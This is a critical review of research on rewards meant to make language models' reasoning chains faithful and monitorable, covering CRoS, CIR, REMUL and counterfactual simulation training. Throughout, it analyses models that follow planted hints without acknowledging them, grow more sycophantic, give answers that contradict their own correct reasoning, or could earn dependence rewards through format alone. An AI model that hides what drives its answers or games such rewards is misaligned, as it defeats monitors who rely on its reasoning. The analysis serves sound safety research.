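| Reward | Trained puzzles | Unseen, 500 problems | Unseen, 2,500 problems | CoT-Pass@K | Hint acknowledgement |
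|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| Early cut-off | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 41.3 | 4.8 |
| CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 10.7 |
| Inserted mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 16.1 |
| SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 37.9 | 13.3 |
| CRoS | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 34.0 |

No auxiliary reward improved on outcome-only training for the puzzles used in training. On unseen puzzles, CRoS led outcome-only training by 5.0 points in the first test but by only 1.3 in the larger second test. SR and inserted mistakes did better than outcome-only training in the first test but worse in the second.

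For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on unseen puzzles was 56.4% after outcome-only training, 54.6% with inserted mistakes and 58.4% with CRoS. The averages over five levels of difficulty were 50.6%, 48.9% and 53.6%, respectively. The researchers did not test CIR or SR at this size.

They suggest that CRoS helps most on hard problems, where a model may need its chain more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) gives some support for this premise. Altering one step in Gemma models' chains affected the answer more often on tasks the model found harder. But the gains from CRoS do not consistently increase with difficulty. In the larger test of the 4-billion-parameter model, CRoS scored 3.0 points higher than outcome-only training on the easiest puzzles, 1.2 lower on medium-hard ones and 4.1 higher on the hardest. With the 12-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.4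 points lower than outcome-only training on the hardest puzzles.

### How much of the lead could be chance?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models on the same questions. The standard error of the difference is about that of one model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. For an accuracy of 46.8% on 500 problems, this is 2.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 4.4. The 5.0-point lead over outcome-only training just exceeds this margin, the 3.0-point lead over SR falls within it, and CIR's 7.6-point deficit is well outside it.

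With 2,500 problems, the margin falls to about 2 points, still more than the 1.3-point lead. CRoS averaged 40.2% across all five difficulty levels in the larger test, and outcome-only training averaged 38.5%. The margin for that average is under 1 point, so the choice of test problems probably does not explain the difference between these two trained models.

Repeating the training with other random seeds could still give a different result, and Yu, Chen and colleagues report no such repeats. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.7 points across three GRPO runs, depending on the mathematics benchmark. *SD-Search* (2026) found standard deviations of roughly 0.6 to 2.8 points across five runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching. If accuracy on the unseen puzzles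 had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is more than CRoS's lead in the larger test.

The researchers also trained both versions in three other settings, which partly makes up for the missing seeds. CRoS led outcome-only training by 5.8 points after training on Survo alone, by 0.2 after training on five kinds of game, and by 2.0 with the larger model. It also led in the main experiment. If the two rewards were equally good, CRoS would lead in all four about one time in 16.

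### Why CIR preserved accuracy in one study but not in the other

CIR's low score on unseen puzzles is compatible with the finding by Yu and colleagues at Stanford that a CIR reward preserved accuracy, because they measured accuracy on the tasks they trained on. The two studies roughly agree on trained tasks. Gemma solved 32.5% of the trained puzzles with CIR and 34.5% with the outcome reward alone, a difference well within sampling error for 200 problems. On unseen puzzles, it solved 34.2% with CIR and 41.8% with the outcome reward alone, while the untrained model solved 37.0%.

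Short chains could explain this. A model that has practised a kind of puzzle thousands of times may need little written reasoning to solve it, but it has more to work out when the puzzle is unfamiliar. With CIR, the model wrote very short chains on the unseen puzzles, where written reasoning helped.

The way CIR entered the reward also affected accuracy. Yu, Chen and colleagues followed the Stanford team in using the raw score with a weight of 1. When they instead ranked the CIR scores and used a weight of 0.3, as they had for CRoS, accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 34.2% to 39.4%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to outcome-only training. Ranking also improved accuracy with CRoS. At a weight of 1, raw CRoS scores gave an average accuracy of 34.5% across difficulty levels and ranked scores gave 39.8%, compared with 38.0% for outcome-only training.

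CIR does not always do worse on unseen puzzles. When trained only on Survo, the model with the CIR reward solved 43.4% of the unseen puzzles, while the outcome-only model solved 39.2%. Without repeat runs, it is hard to tell whether this reversal comes from the training puzzles or from chance.

### Sounder chains, or more right answers?

CRoS has the highest CoT-Pass@K for every K reported, which Yu, Chen and colleagues present as better reasoning. At K = 1, dividing this measure by ordinary accuracy gives the share of right answers with a sound chain, which for CRoS is 42% (19.4% divided by 45.8%). The share is also between 42% and 43% for the outcome-only and untrained models. CRoS therefore produced more sound solutions mainly because it produced more right answers.

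The 12-billion-parameter model did improve on this share. By the same calculation, 46% of its right answers had sound chains after outcome-only training and 51% did after CRoS. Training with inserted mistakes brought the share to 54%, so rewarding dependence on step order was not the most effective way to raise it.

### Mentioning hints and following them

The researchers measured how often the model acknowledged hints, using 27 kinds of puzzle and four kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer on a question that the model had got right without it. After CRoS training, 34.0% of the chains that followed a hint acknowledged its influence, compared with 18.8% after outcome-only training and 20.2% for the untrained model, which the researchers use as their baseline. Under a stricter count, which required the chain to name the source of the hint, the rates were 26.0% for CRoS and 13.3%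 for outcome-only training.

CRoS also made the model easier to sway. The sycophancy rate, averaged over the same four kinds of hint, was 10.6% before training, 13.9% after outcome-only training and 21.8% after CRoS. If this rate is the share of answers that switched to the hint, the model followed hints without saying so on about 8% of questions before training, 11% after outcome-only training and 14% after CRoS. In that case, someone monitoring the chains after CRoS would catch a larger share of the hint-driven answers but miss a larger number of them.

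Even before CRoS training, Gemma-3-4B usually mentioned the professor's hint at least once when Zaman and Srivastava sampled it repeatedly. Training may therefore have changed how often the model mentions a hint rather than how it uses its chain. In one example, the CRoS-trained model correctly calculated the chance of two heads in six coin flips as 0.234375, noted in its chain that the question's metadata gave 0.24609375, and answered with the metadata's number instead of its own result.

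Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the sycophancy may be a side effect of the model relying more on its chain, which leaves it more exposed to whatever enters the chain. They offer the same explanation for a fall in refusals. On AbstentionBench, a test that includes unanswerable questions, the model declined 64.9% of the time after CRoS and 68.7% after outcome-only training. Both changes fit their account, but they would also occur if the model had simply become more willing to accept what a prompt suggests.

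### What a frozen copy can show

The frozen copy never changes, so the model in training can raise its CRoS score only by changing what it writes. The score measures how much the starting model needs the steps in order, but the trained model may not need the steps at all. Before training, Gemma solved only 2.0% of the two kinds of training puzzle, so the frozen copy must rely mostly on the chain. The trained model solves 34.5% and may have learned to reach some of those answers without written working. It could still earn the full reward for them by writing an orderly derivation that the frozen copy needs. In this respect CRoS is closer to SR, which also depends on another reader, than to CIR, which uses the trained model's own probabilities.

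An experimenter could easily test the trained model directly by shuffling its chains, or changing one step, and having it answer instead of the frozen copy. Running the same test on the outcome-only model would show whether CRoS had increased reliance on the chains. The researchers report no such comparison, so their evidence on reliance is indirect.

### Does shuffling leave the information intact?

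Shuffling keeps the words in each line but can change what they mean. A line such as "add this to the previous total" refers to something else once it moves. Shuffling also moves the line that states the answer, and that change may matter more than the change in the order of the reasoning.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school word problems. The models' answers matched the last number in the chain at least 96% of the time, and over 90% of the time even when the answer was wrong. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy, but keeping the answer line at the end and shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the lost accuracy in a Qwen model and 93% in a Llama model. If Gemma-3-4B also takes its answer from the last number in the chain, CRoS may mostly reward stating the answer once, in the last line.

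That may not fully carry over. An older Gemma model was much less likely to copy a wrong number from the end of a chain, and shuffling did more harm on logic tasks without numerical answers. Computing the CRoS score with the last line kept in place would separate the two effects.

A shuffled chain is also unlike anything the model would normally write. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found that an edit can change the process it is supposed to measure. The researchers changed a digit in one step of a 20-billion-parameter model's addition, and on average the next step followed the change only 39.3% of the time. When they made the change inside the network instead, the model usually followed it in the middle layers but not in earlier or later ones. They argue that the early layers detect something wrong with an edited chain and that the model then works around it. The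 North Carolina team's objection to cutting and corrupting chains may therefore also apply to shuffling them.

An alternative to editing a chain artificially is resampling, in which the model rewrites the chain from a chosen point, so the new text is still its own. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling.

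### Sound reasoning with interchangeable steps

In the chain for 17 × 24, the two multiplications can come in either order. Other sound arguments consist almost entirely of interchangeable steps, such as ruling out four suspects with four separate clues. Shuffling such a chain should barely change the answer's probability, so the chain would get a low F. If another correct rollout is more sequential, the chain with interchangeable steps ranks below it and gets a lower reward, possibly even a negative advantage, even though its reasoning is sound. Shuffling should also have little effect on chains that restate the facts they use in each line or confirm the answer several times, so these should score low too, although both practices can make reasoning easier to check.

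A chain that proposes a wrong answer and then corrects it should score high, because shuffling can put the wrong answer last. This may partly explain why CRoS, unlike the inserted-mistake reward, did not suppress exploration. But correcting a deliberate mistake would earn the same reward as correcting a real one.

On competition mathematics, larger models' answers can depend almost entirely on the chain but hardly at all on the order of its lines. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of chains from three models with 32 to 671 billion parameters and made each model answer immediately. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed within about 1 point of its original level. Without any chain, two of the models got every answer wrong and the third got 4% right. Order mattered more in programming, where shuffling lowered accuracy by 2 to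 10 points.

For mathematics chains like these, F could be close to zero even when the model relies on them completely. CRoS would still rank the correct rollouts from −0.3 to 0.3, so small and perhaps meaningless differences in F would produce full-size updates.

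## A dependence reward that made no measurable difference

The evidence for CRoS comes from single training runs, so chance may explain part of its lead. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained three models with each of their rewards. One rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning when deciding whether to speak in a group conversation. It produced no measurable improvement in the model's decisions or its dependence on its reasoning. By contrast, the CIR reward had raised CIR on puzzles, and the training in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) raised it on two sets of programming tasks.

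### Deciding whether to speak

The conversations come from an earlier Duke University project described in *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 16,000 conversations around questions from Yahoo Answers. Each has two to six human speakers and an AI assistant that occasionally steps in, for example to correct a mistake or supply a fact. At each turn, the model being tested receives the last eight messages and either speaks or stays silent. A turn calls for speaking if GPT-4 Turbo had the assistant speak there, which is the case for about 13% of turns.

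Mendi and Bent used Qwen3-8B, which can decide whether to speak with or without first writing a reasoning chain. Without a chain, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments that called for silence. With a chain, it spoke at only 23.2% of those moments, but it stayed silent at 57.9% of the moments that called for speaking.

They trained the model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per moment. A wrong decision earned 0, and a correct one earned

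reward = 1 + 0.3 × dependence

Dependence is 1 if cutting the chain short would have changed the model's decision, and 0 otherwise. With only two options, any decision that differs from the correct one is wrong, so the bonus goes to chains that would have led to a mistake if they had stopped early. A second version compared the model's decision with the one it would have made after an empty chain instead of a shortened one.

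### Decision quality

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for speaking and one for silence. Each score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with the share of moments calling for that option that it caught. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher speaking score to a random moment that calls for speaking than to a random moment that calls for silence, so guessing would score 0.5. The test had 400 moments, and the published error rates imply that 38 of them called for speaking.

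| Training | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it should not (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.637 | 16 | 84 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.520 | 0.640 | 23 | 119 |
| Bonus, compared with an empty chain | 0.549 | 0.622 | 20 | 92 |
| Bonus, compared with a shortened chain | 0.500 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Imitation of correct decisions, without reasoning | 0.620 | not reported | 35 | 100 |

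The accuracy reward made the model speak more often, but no better at telling when to speak from when to stay silent. The model spoke at seven more of the right moments and interrupted 35 more times, while AUROC hardly changed.

The bonus model's lead is too small to mean much. If it had missed two more of the 38 moments, its macro-F1 would have been 0.536, the same as the untrained model's. The AUROC values are just as uncertain. Another model in the study had an AUROC of 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.74.

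Mendi and Bent also attribute the differences in macro-F1 to variation between training runs, but they report repeat runs only for dependence. The earlier project gives a rough idea of the variation in macro-F1. When Nama and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same task without reasoning, its macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.015 across three runs, even with 21,687 test moments.

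### Does the content of the chain matter, or only its presence?

Cutting a chain short also disrupts the usual format of a response. Qwen3-8B speaks almost every time when it has no chain, so this disruption alone may make it speak more often, whatever the chain contained.

To separate the two effects, Mendi and Bent replaced the chain with neutral filler text of the same length. Filler changed 40.3% of the untrained model's decisions, while cutting the chain in half changed 27.7%. They attribute the difference of 12.6 percentage points to content, since the first half of the real chain preserved that many more decisions than filler did. *CASE* (2026) counts every answer that changes under filler as a sign of reliance, so the same model would score 40.3% on its measure.

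The control is imperfect because half a real chain also looks more like normal reasoning than filler does, so format may still account for some of the 12.6 points. A chain written for a different conversation would be a better control because it would change the content and keep the form, as Li and colleagues did with swapped picture descriptions.

A model could earn the bonus through format alone. For example, when silence is correct, the model could write an irrelevant chain and stay silent. If cutting the chain makes it revert to speaking, its decision has changed and it earns 1.3. Nearly all the changes that Mendi and Bent observed were towards speaking, so the bonus was mostly available for correct silence rather than correct speech. They suggest basing future rewards on a comparison that controls for format.

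The version with an empty chain has another problem. At the start of training, the model speaks almost every time it is given an empty chain. Nearly every correct rollout therefore earns 1.3 when silence is correct and 1 when speaking is correct. Because the correct rollouts in a group get almost the same bonus, GRPO's normalisation cancels it. At first, this version would have trained the model in almost the same way as the accuracy reward.

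Format can also mislead experimenters in mathematics. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) inserted errors into the last third of worked solutions to school word problems and gave the solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The large drop came mainly from the model copying the stated answer. This effect nearly vanished in a 32-billion-parameter model, so it may matter less for larger models.

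### Three runs of each reward

The table shows the effect of content for each training run, measured as the difference between filler and half a chain. The bonus runs in the table used the shortened chain, so these are not the models that scored a macro-F1 of 0.549.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| With the bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

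The untrained model scored 0.126, higher than any trained model. An experimenter who had done only the second run of each would have credited the bonus with a gain of 0.18, while the third run of each would have suggested that it did harm.

The effect was statistically significant across test items in all six runs, including the one where it was negative. Because the effect still varied so much between runs, Mendi and Bent treat each training run, rather than each test item, as one observation when they compare rewards.

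The bonus runs average 0.055 higher than the accuracy-only runs, which are the fairer comparison. That difference is about one standard error, and three runs of each reward are too few to tell whether the bonus limited a decline in dependence or did nothing.

Mendi and Bent state that the rewarded quantity did not improve. However, the bonus rewarded any change of decision after a cut, while they subtract the effect of format from their figures for trained models. If the model had learned to earn the bonus through format, the raw rate of changed decisions should have risen while the effect of content stayed flat. If the raw rate did not rise, the model never learned to earn the bonus, and exploiting format cannot explain the result. Publishing the raw rates for the trained models would help settle which of these happened.

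Variation between runs is a particular concern for behaviour that the outcome reward does not directly train. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that how models disclose their failures can vary far more between runs than their ability at the task. Variation in accuracy is sometimes smaller than the gain from reinforcement learning. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), repeated runs differed by about 2 points, and the gain was about 5.

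### When every rollout makes the same mistake

If all eight rollouts choose silence when the model should speak, they all earn 0 and the group gives no signal. The bonus cannot help on moments that the model consistently gets wrong, because only correct decisions receive it. It can add a signal when all eight are correct.

Unanimous groups are common when there are only two options. A model that makes the same choice 99% of the time will make it in all eight rollouts in 92% of groups. In Mendi and Bent's original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups gave no signal. A whole run had 150 updates with 16 groups each, so only about 150 of its 2,400 groups gave any signal.

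They then made the sampling more random, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 updates. Only about 3 in 16 groups now gave no signal, but macro-F1 levelled off at about the same value. This is weak evidence that the missing signal was not the whole explanation. They tracked progress on just 60 moments, and the model should have spoken at only about eight of them if the usual 13% applied. The groups that still gave no signal may also have included the model's most confident mistakes.

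The problem also occurs in tasks other than two-way decisions. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school word problems with four rollouts per question. In one run, 69% of groups gave no signal, and in most of those every answer was wrong. The researchers then gave each correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Accuracy averaged 73.8% over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for the usual method, which scores answers relative to others in their group. With groups of eight, the usual method reached 81.7%.

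He, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They add artificial rewards when calculating a group's average and spread, which improved mathematics accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

Restoring the signal clearly helped in mathematics, so it is puzzling that it did not help here. One possible reason is that the labels were arbitrary, since GPT-4 Turbo could often have let the assistant speak a turn earlier or later. But the model that imitated correct decisions reached 0.620, so the reasoning models could have learned more from the data. Mendi and Bent suggest trying methods that compare rewards with a standard from outside the group. Such a method should suit a two-way decision, because making the wrong choice less likely makes the right one more likely.

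### When the decision forms

Mendi and Bent also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations, to predict whether the model would speak. Before the chain, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, little better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the chain and reached 0.976 at the end. In the model that had learned to decide without reasoning, the AUROC was already 0.997 before any output.

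This suggests that the reasoning model usually reaches its decision late in the chain, and that a chain cut in half stops before the decision has formed. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning produces the decision. If a chain ends by concluding that the assistant should stay silent, the probe may only be detecting that text. The main probe tests also used three-line extracts, and in full conversations the decision was already modestly detectable before the chain began. The overall pattern was much the same after training with either reward.

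An automated classifier found one apparent improvement in the chains. The kind of help they said the conversation needed matched the kind in the original scenario in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after accuracy-only training and 47.4% with the bonus. But two people who labelled 120 chains chose the same category only 38.3% of the time, so these differences may be noise in the labels. Even a real improvement would not be evidence of greater reliance.

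### From a two-way decision to longer reasoning

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that lucky guesses are a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. A random guess is almost never right on an open-ended calculation, but it is right half the time when the choice is between speaking and silence. An outcome reward therefore does less to encourage better reasoning in the Duke model.

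Qwen3-8B speaks by default whenever its chain is missing, which also makes the effect of format unusually large. Damaging the chain may have less effect on the answers of a model without such a default. If that model cannot answer without written working, a changed answer is more likely to reflect lost content. Garcia's results show that experimenters still need a control for format in such cases.

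The lack of improvement may be the finding least likely to hold on other tasks. The best 8-billion-parameter model in the study made its decisions without any reasoning, so a model gains little on this task by depending on its chain of thought. A dependence reward would have more chance to help on hard mathematics, where outcome-only training already raised CIR.

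## Rewarding reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

Cutting a chain short can change a model's answer simply because the model rarely sees broken reasoning. A reward can avoid this problem by leaving the model's answer alone and testing whether a second model, the reader, can follow the chain. SR did this on the forty puzzles by showing the reader the whole chain. Two later designs give the reader a harder task. In REMUL, the reader sees only the first part of the chain and has to finish it. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the reader sees the whole response and has to predict how the first model would answer a slightly different question.

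### How REMUL works

REMUL stands for Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call the model in training the speaker. It writes a chain and an answer, and a program keeps the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the chain's lines. Three listener models continue the reasoning from each of these openings without seeing the speaker's answer. This produces nine listener answers, and the speaker's reward is the number that match its own:

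match reward = number of listener answers equal to the speaker's answer

The reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the speaker answers B and eight listener answers are also B, the speaker receives a reward of 8 even when the right answer is C.

Matches also depend on which answer the listeners already prefer. If most of them would choose B without seeing the chain, a rollout that answers B will get matches even if its chain contributes little. GRPO would therefore reinforce popular answers as well as clearer chains. Subtracting the matches that listeners produce without the chain would separate the two effects, but REMUL has no such baseline.

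Sivakumaran and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The questions came from five tasks where written reasoning reliably helps, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps. The listeners were the same two models and Ministral 3 14B. When they used three copies of Qwen3-14B as listeners instead, accuracy was about the same, but hint acknowledgement was 2 percentage points lower on the two test sets they tried.

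### Results on other benchmarks

They tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, logic puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, murder mysteries from MuSR, and formal logic problems from FOLIO. The table gives averages over the four sets for Qwen3-14B. In the last two columns, a higher score means that cutting or corrupting the chain did more damage to the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledgement | Early cut-off | Inserted mistakes |
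|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Outcome reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Match reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Sum of match and outcome rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL (match reward, then training on answers) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

REMUL improved on the untrained model on all four measures. Compared with outcome-only training, the fairer baseline, REMUL scored 1.0 point lower on accuracy and 4.8 points higher on hint acknowledgement. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it scored 1.6 points lower and 3.9 points higher. The table has no run that used REMUL's gentler method of training on answers without first training on the match reward, so that method may account for part of the difference.

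Some of the hint results come from very few cases. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 chains) before training to 59.3% (35 of 59) after it. On ZebraLogicBench, the largest set, it rose from 67.3% of 1,247 chains to 70.1% of 1,261, an increase of about one and a half standard errors. The rate rose on all four sets and for both models, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. But Sivakumaran and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs. They also detected acknowledgement by searching for phrases such as "You think" and "Hint", which can appear in a chain that rejects the hint.

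REMUL also slightly raised the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that switched to match the hint, from 38.6% to 41.8%. If the acknowledgement rates in the table apply to these cases, the model followed a hint without mentioning it on about 13% of questions both before and after training. The acknowledgement rate would then have risen only because the model openly followed hints more often.

### Why adding the two rewards failed

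Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried a plain sum, in which a correct answer was worth three matches:

total reward = match reward + 3 × outcome reward

Each reward rose when the researchers trained with it alone. When they trained with the sum of the two, the match reward rose more slowly and correctness stagnated. On the four test sets, the model trained on the sum was 1.5 points less accurate than the untrained model and acknowledged hints less often. The researchers conclude that the two rewards conflict.

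One explanation is the scale of the rewards. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the two rewards as equal, but under their formula matches can contribute 9 and correctness only 3. A wrong answer therefore gets a higher total reward than a right one if it has at least four more matches. This could easily happen on a hard question where the listeners make the same mistake as the speaker. The table shows an invented group of five rollouts, the same group size the researchers used in training.

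| Rollouts | Outcome reward | Matches | Total | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the right answer | 1 | 3 | 6 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| Three with the wrong answer | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.82 | −0.82 |

The update makes the wrong answer more likely, whereas the outcome reward alone would have made it less likely. On easier questions, the listeners would tend to agree with the right answer, so both rewards would make that answer more likely. Across a mix of easy and hard questions, the updates could partly cancel out.

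GRPO's normalisation may add to the problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one rollout scores 0 on both rewards and the other scores 1 on only one of them, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second rollout scores 1 on both, so GRPO doesn't reinforce satisfying both aims any more strongly than satisfying one. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

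Normalising the two rewards separately would not by itself have resolved the conflict in the invented group. Each right answer would get 1.22 for correctness and −1.22 for its matches, and each wrong answer would get −0.82 and 0.82. These values cancel, so the model would learn nothing from the group. Halving the weight on matches as well would leave each right answer with an advantage of 0.61. Giving the match reward only to right answers would also have kept them ahead, but Sivakumaran and colleagues report no such run.

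### Training on the answer separately

To solve this, the researchers trained for the two aims one after the other. The speaker first learns from the match reward alone. It then learns to produce the correct answer by imitation, with only the final answer's tokens counting towards the error. This second stage adjusts a small set of added parameters, which the researchers then merge into the model. Because the reasoning tokens do not count towards this error, the stage does not directly teach the model to write any particular reasoning.

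The second stage raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.0% but reversed a little of the gain on the other three measures. It could also make the model's answers depend less on its chains. When a chain leads to the wrong conclusion, this training still pushes the model towards the right answer, which teaches it to contradict its own reasoning. The researchers did not report a check of answer consistency, which would show whether this happened.

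### Shorter and more direct chains

After training with REMUL, Qwen3-14B's reasoning chains were 6% shorter on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 1% shorter on ZebraLogicBench and 8% shorter on FOLIO, but 3% longer on MuSR. Phrases that often mark a change of direction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", became less frequent on all four datasets, falling from an average of 4.2 to 3.8. Another model rated the new chains slightly easier to read.

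The way REMUL cuts the chain probably explains the change. Suppose the first third of a speaker's chain builds a case that the gardener committed a murder, and the rest brings in an alibi and concludes that the cook did it. A listener that receives the first quarter gets only the case against the gardener. Unless it finds the alibi itself, it will answer that the gardener did it, and the mismatch will lower the speaker's reward. A chain that goes straight to the evidence against the cook avoids this loss. The match reward therefore discourages false starts, including those that help in finding an answer.

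This change in style makes the reliance scores harder to interpret. A model that reconsiders less often may catch fewer inserted mistakes, which would raise its score on that test even if it relied on its chain no more than before. A chain with less checking at the end reaches its conclusion relatively later, which raises both the early cut-off score and CIR. MuSR was the only set on which the chains grew longer and the only one on which the early cut-off score fell. Length does not fully explain the changes, though, because the early cut-off score rose about as much on ZebraLogicBench, where chains barely shrank, as on the other two sets.

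Other evidence favours REMUL. Its reward uses neither of these tests, so the model was not directly optimising the scores. The early cut-off score also rose, even though the match reward is higher for chains whose openings already point to the answer, which on its own should lower that score.

A high score on hint tests can be misleading. Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded one copy of Qwen3-14B directly for mentioning hints (last row of the results table). Its acknowledgement rate rose to 78.4%, but its answers depended less on its chain. It had the lowest inserted-mistake score of any version and tied for the lowest early cut-off score.

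### Predicting the answer to a different question

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. They never reward the model for answering correctly. In one of their examples, the question is how strongly the Sun would pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. The options are (A) four times as strongly and (B) twice as strongly. B is correct because the force is proportional to the Sun's mass.

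1. A program creates two versions of the question. In one, a planted comment beside option A marks it as the correct answer and adds that a language model should not see this. The other version has no comment.
2. The model answers both versions. It chooses A with the comment and B without it.
3. The simulator reads the version with the comment, along with the model's chain and its answer, A. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the comment. Before training, the chain simply asserted that A was correct, which gave the simulator no reason to predict B.
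4. When the simulator predicts wrongly, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. The model trains towards the rewritten chain and away from the original one. The whole process then repeats for up to six rounds.

The score for a chain is

score = 1 if the simulator's prediction equals the model's own answer to the other version, and 0 otherwise

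Training then minimises

loss = −R × log p(good chain and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad chain and answer))

where p is the probability that the model gives to a response. (The full formula includes a tiny constant for numerical stability.) The first term falls as the good response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad one becomes less likely. R is a weight that depends on whether the chain made a difference. To find out, Hase and Potts have the simulator predict again with the answer but without the chain. If the chain turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one, R is 5.

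After training, the model worked out that doubling the mass doubles the force. It wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", said it would follow the comment anyway, and answered A. From this reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would answer B without the comment. The reasoning therefore did what the training rewarded, but the model still gave the user the wrong answer.

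### Detecting the influence of planted cues

Hase and Potts tested planted cues with several large models, including gpt-oss-120b, using about 1,000 training questions for most datasets. Every question had two options, and 80% of the cues pointed to the wrong one. Xiong and colleagues had scored their hint tests by multiplying the share of influenced answers detected by the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared. Hase and Potts used the square root of this score, called the G-mean. A simulator that detects half of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others has a G-mean of 70%.

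On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points (the paper's abstract mistakenly calls these accuracy points). On four other datasets, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. Predictions made without the chain of thought hardly improved, so the useful information came from the chain. Describing the test in the prompt raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score by 11 points, while training raised it by about 36.

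Rewriting chains raised G-mean to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight responses per question and reinforced the better ones, took more than ten. On cues the model had not seen in training, rewriting reached a G-mean of 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone. Rewriting kept the average chain at roughly its original 137 words, while reinforcement learning lengthened it to 187.

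This advantage arises because reinforcement learning can reward mentioning a cue only after the model does so by itself, while the rewriter receives both answers and explicit instructions to mention the cue. The rewriter succeeded on almost every chain in this setting.

The method mostly failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's G-mean on these cues only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that recommend an answer. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but generalised badly to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that the model handles negation poorly.

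Accuracy changed little, usually by 1 or 2 points, even though the training didn't reward accuracy. In one test, after gpt-oss-120b trained on school science questions, its accuracy on harder science and engineering questions was 90.1%, compared with 90.2% before training.

### General changes to the question

Planted cues make the task easier because they show the model which feature of the prompt to discuss. Hase and Potts also had a language model write more varied changes, such as asking about a different object or adding evidence. In one pair, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model must decide whether this implies he is hiking. The changed version places him on a mountain trail, and the model answered no both times.

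Before training, the model's reasoning suggested that the man might be on a street, so the simulator predicted a different answer when he was on a trail. After training, the reasoning included the possibility that he was just standing there, which let the simulator predict that the location would not change the answer.

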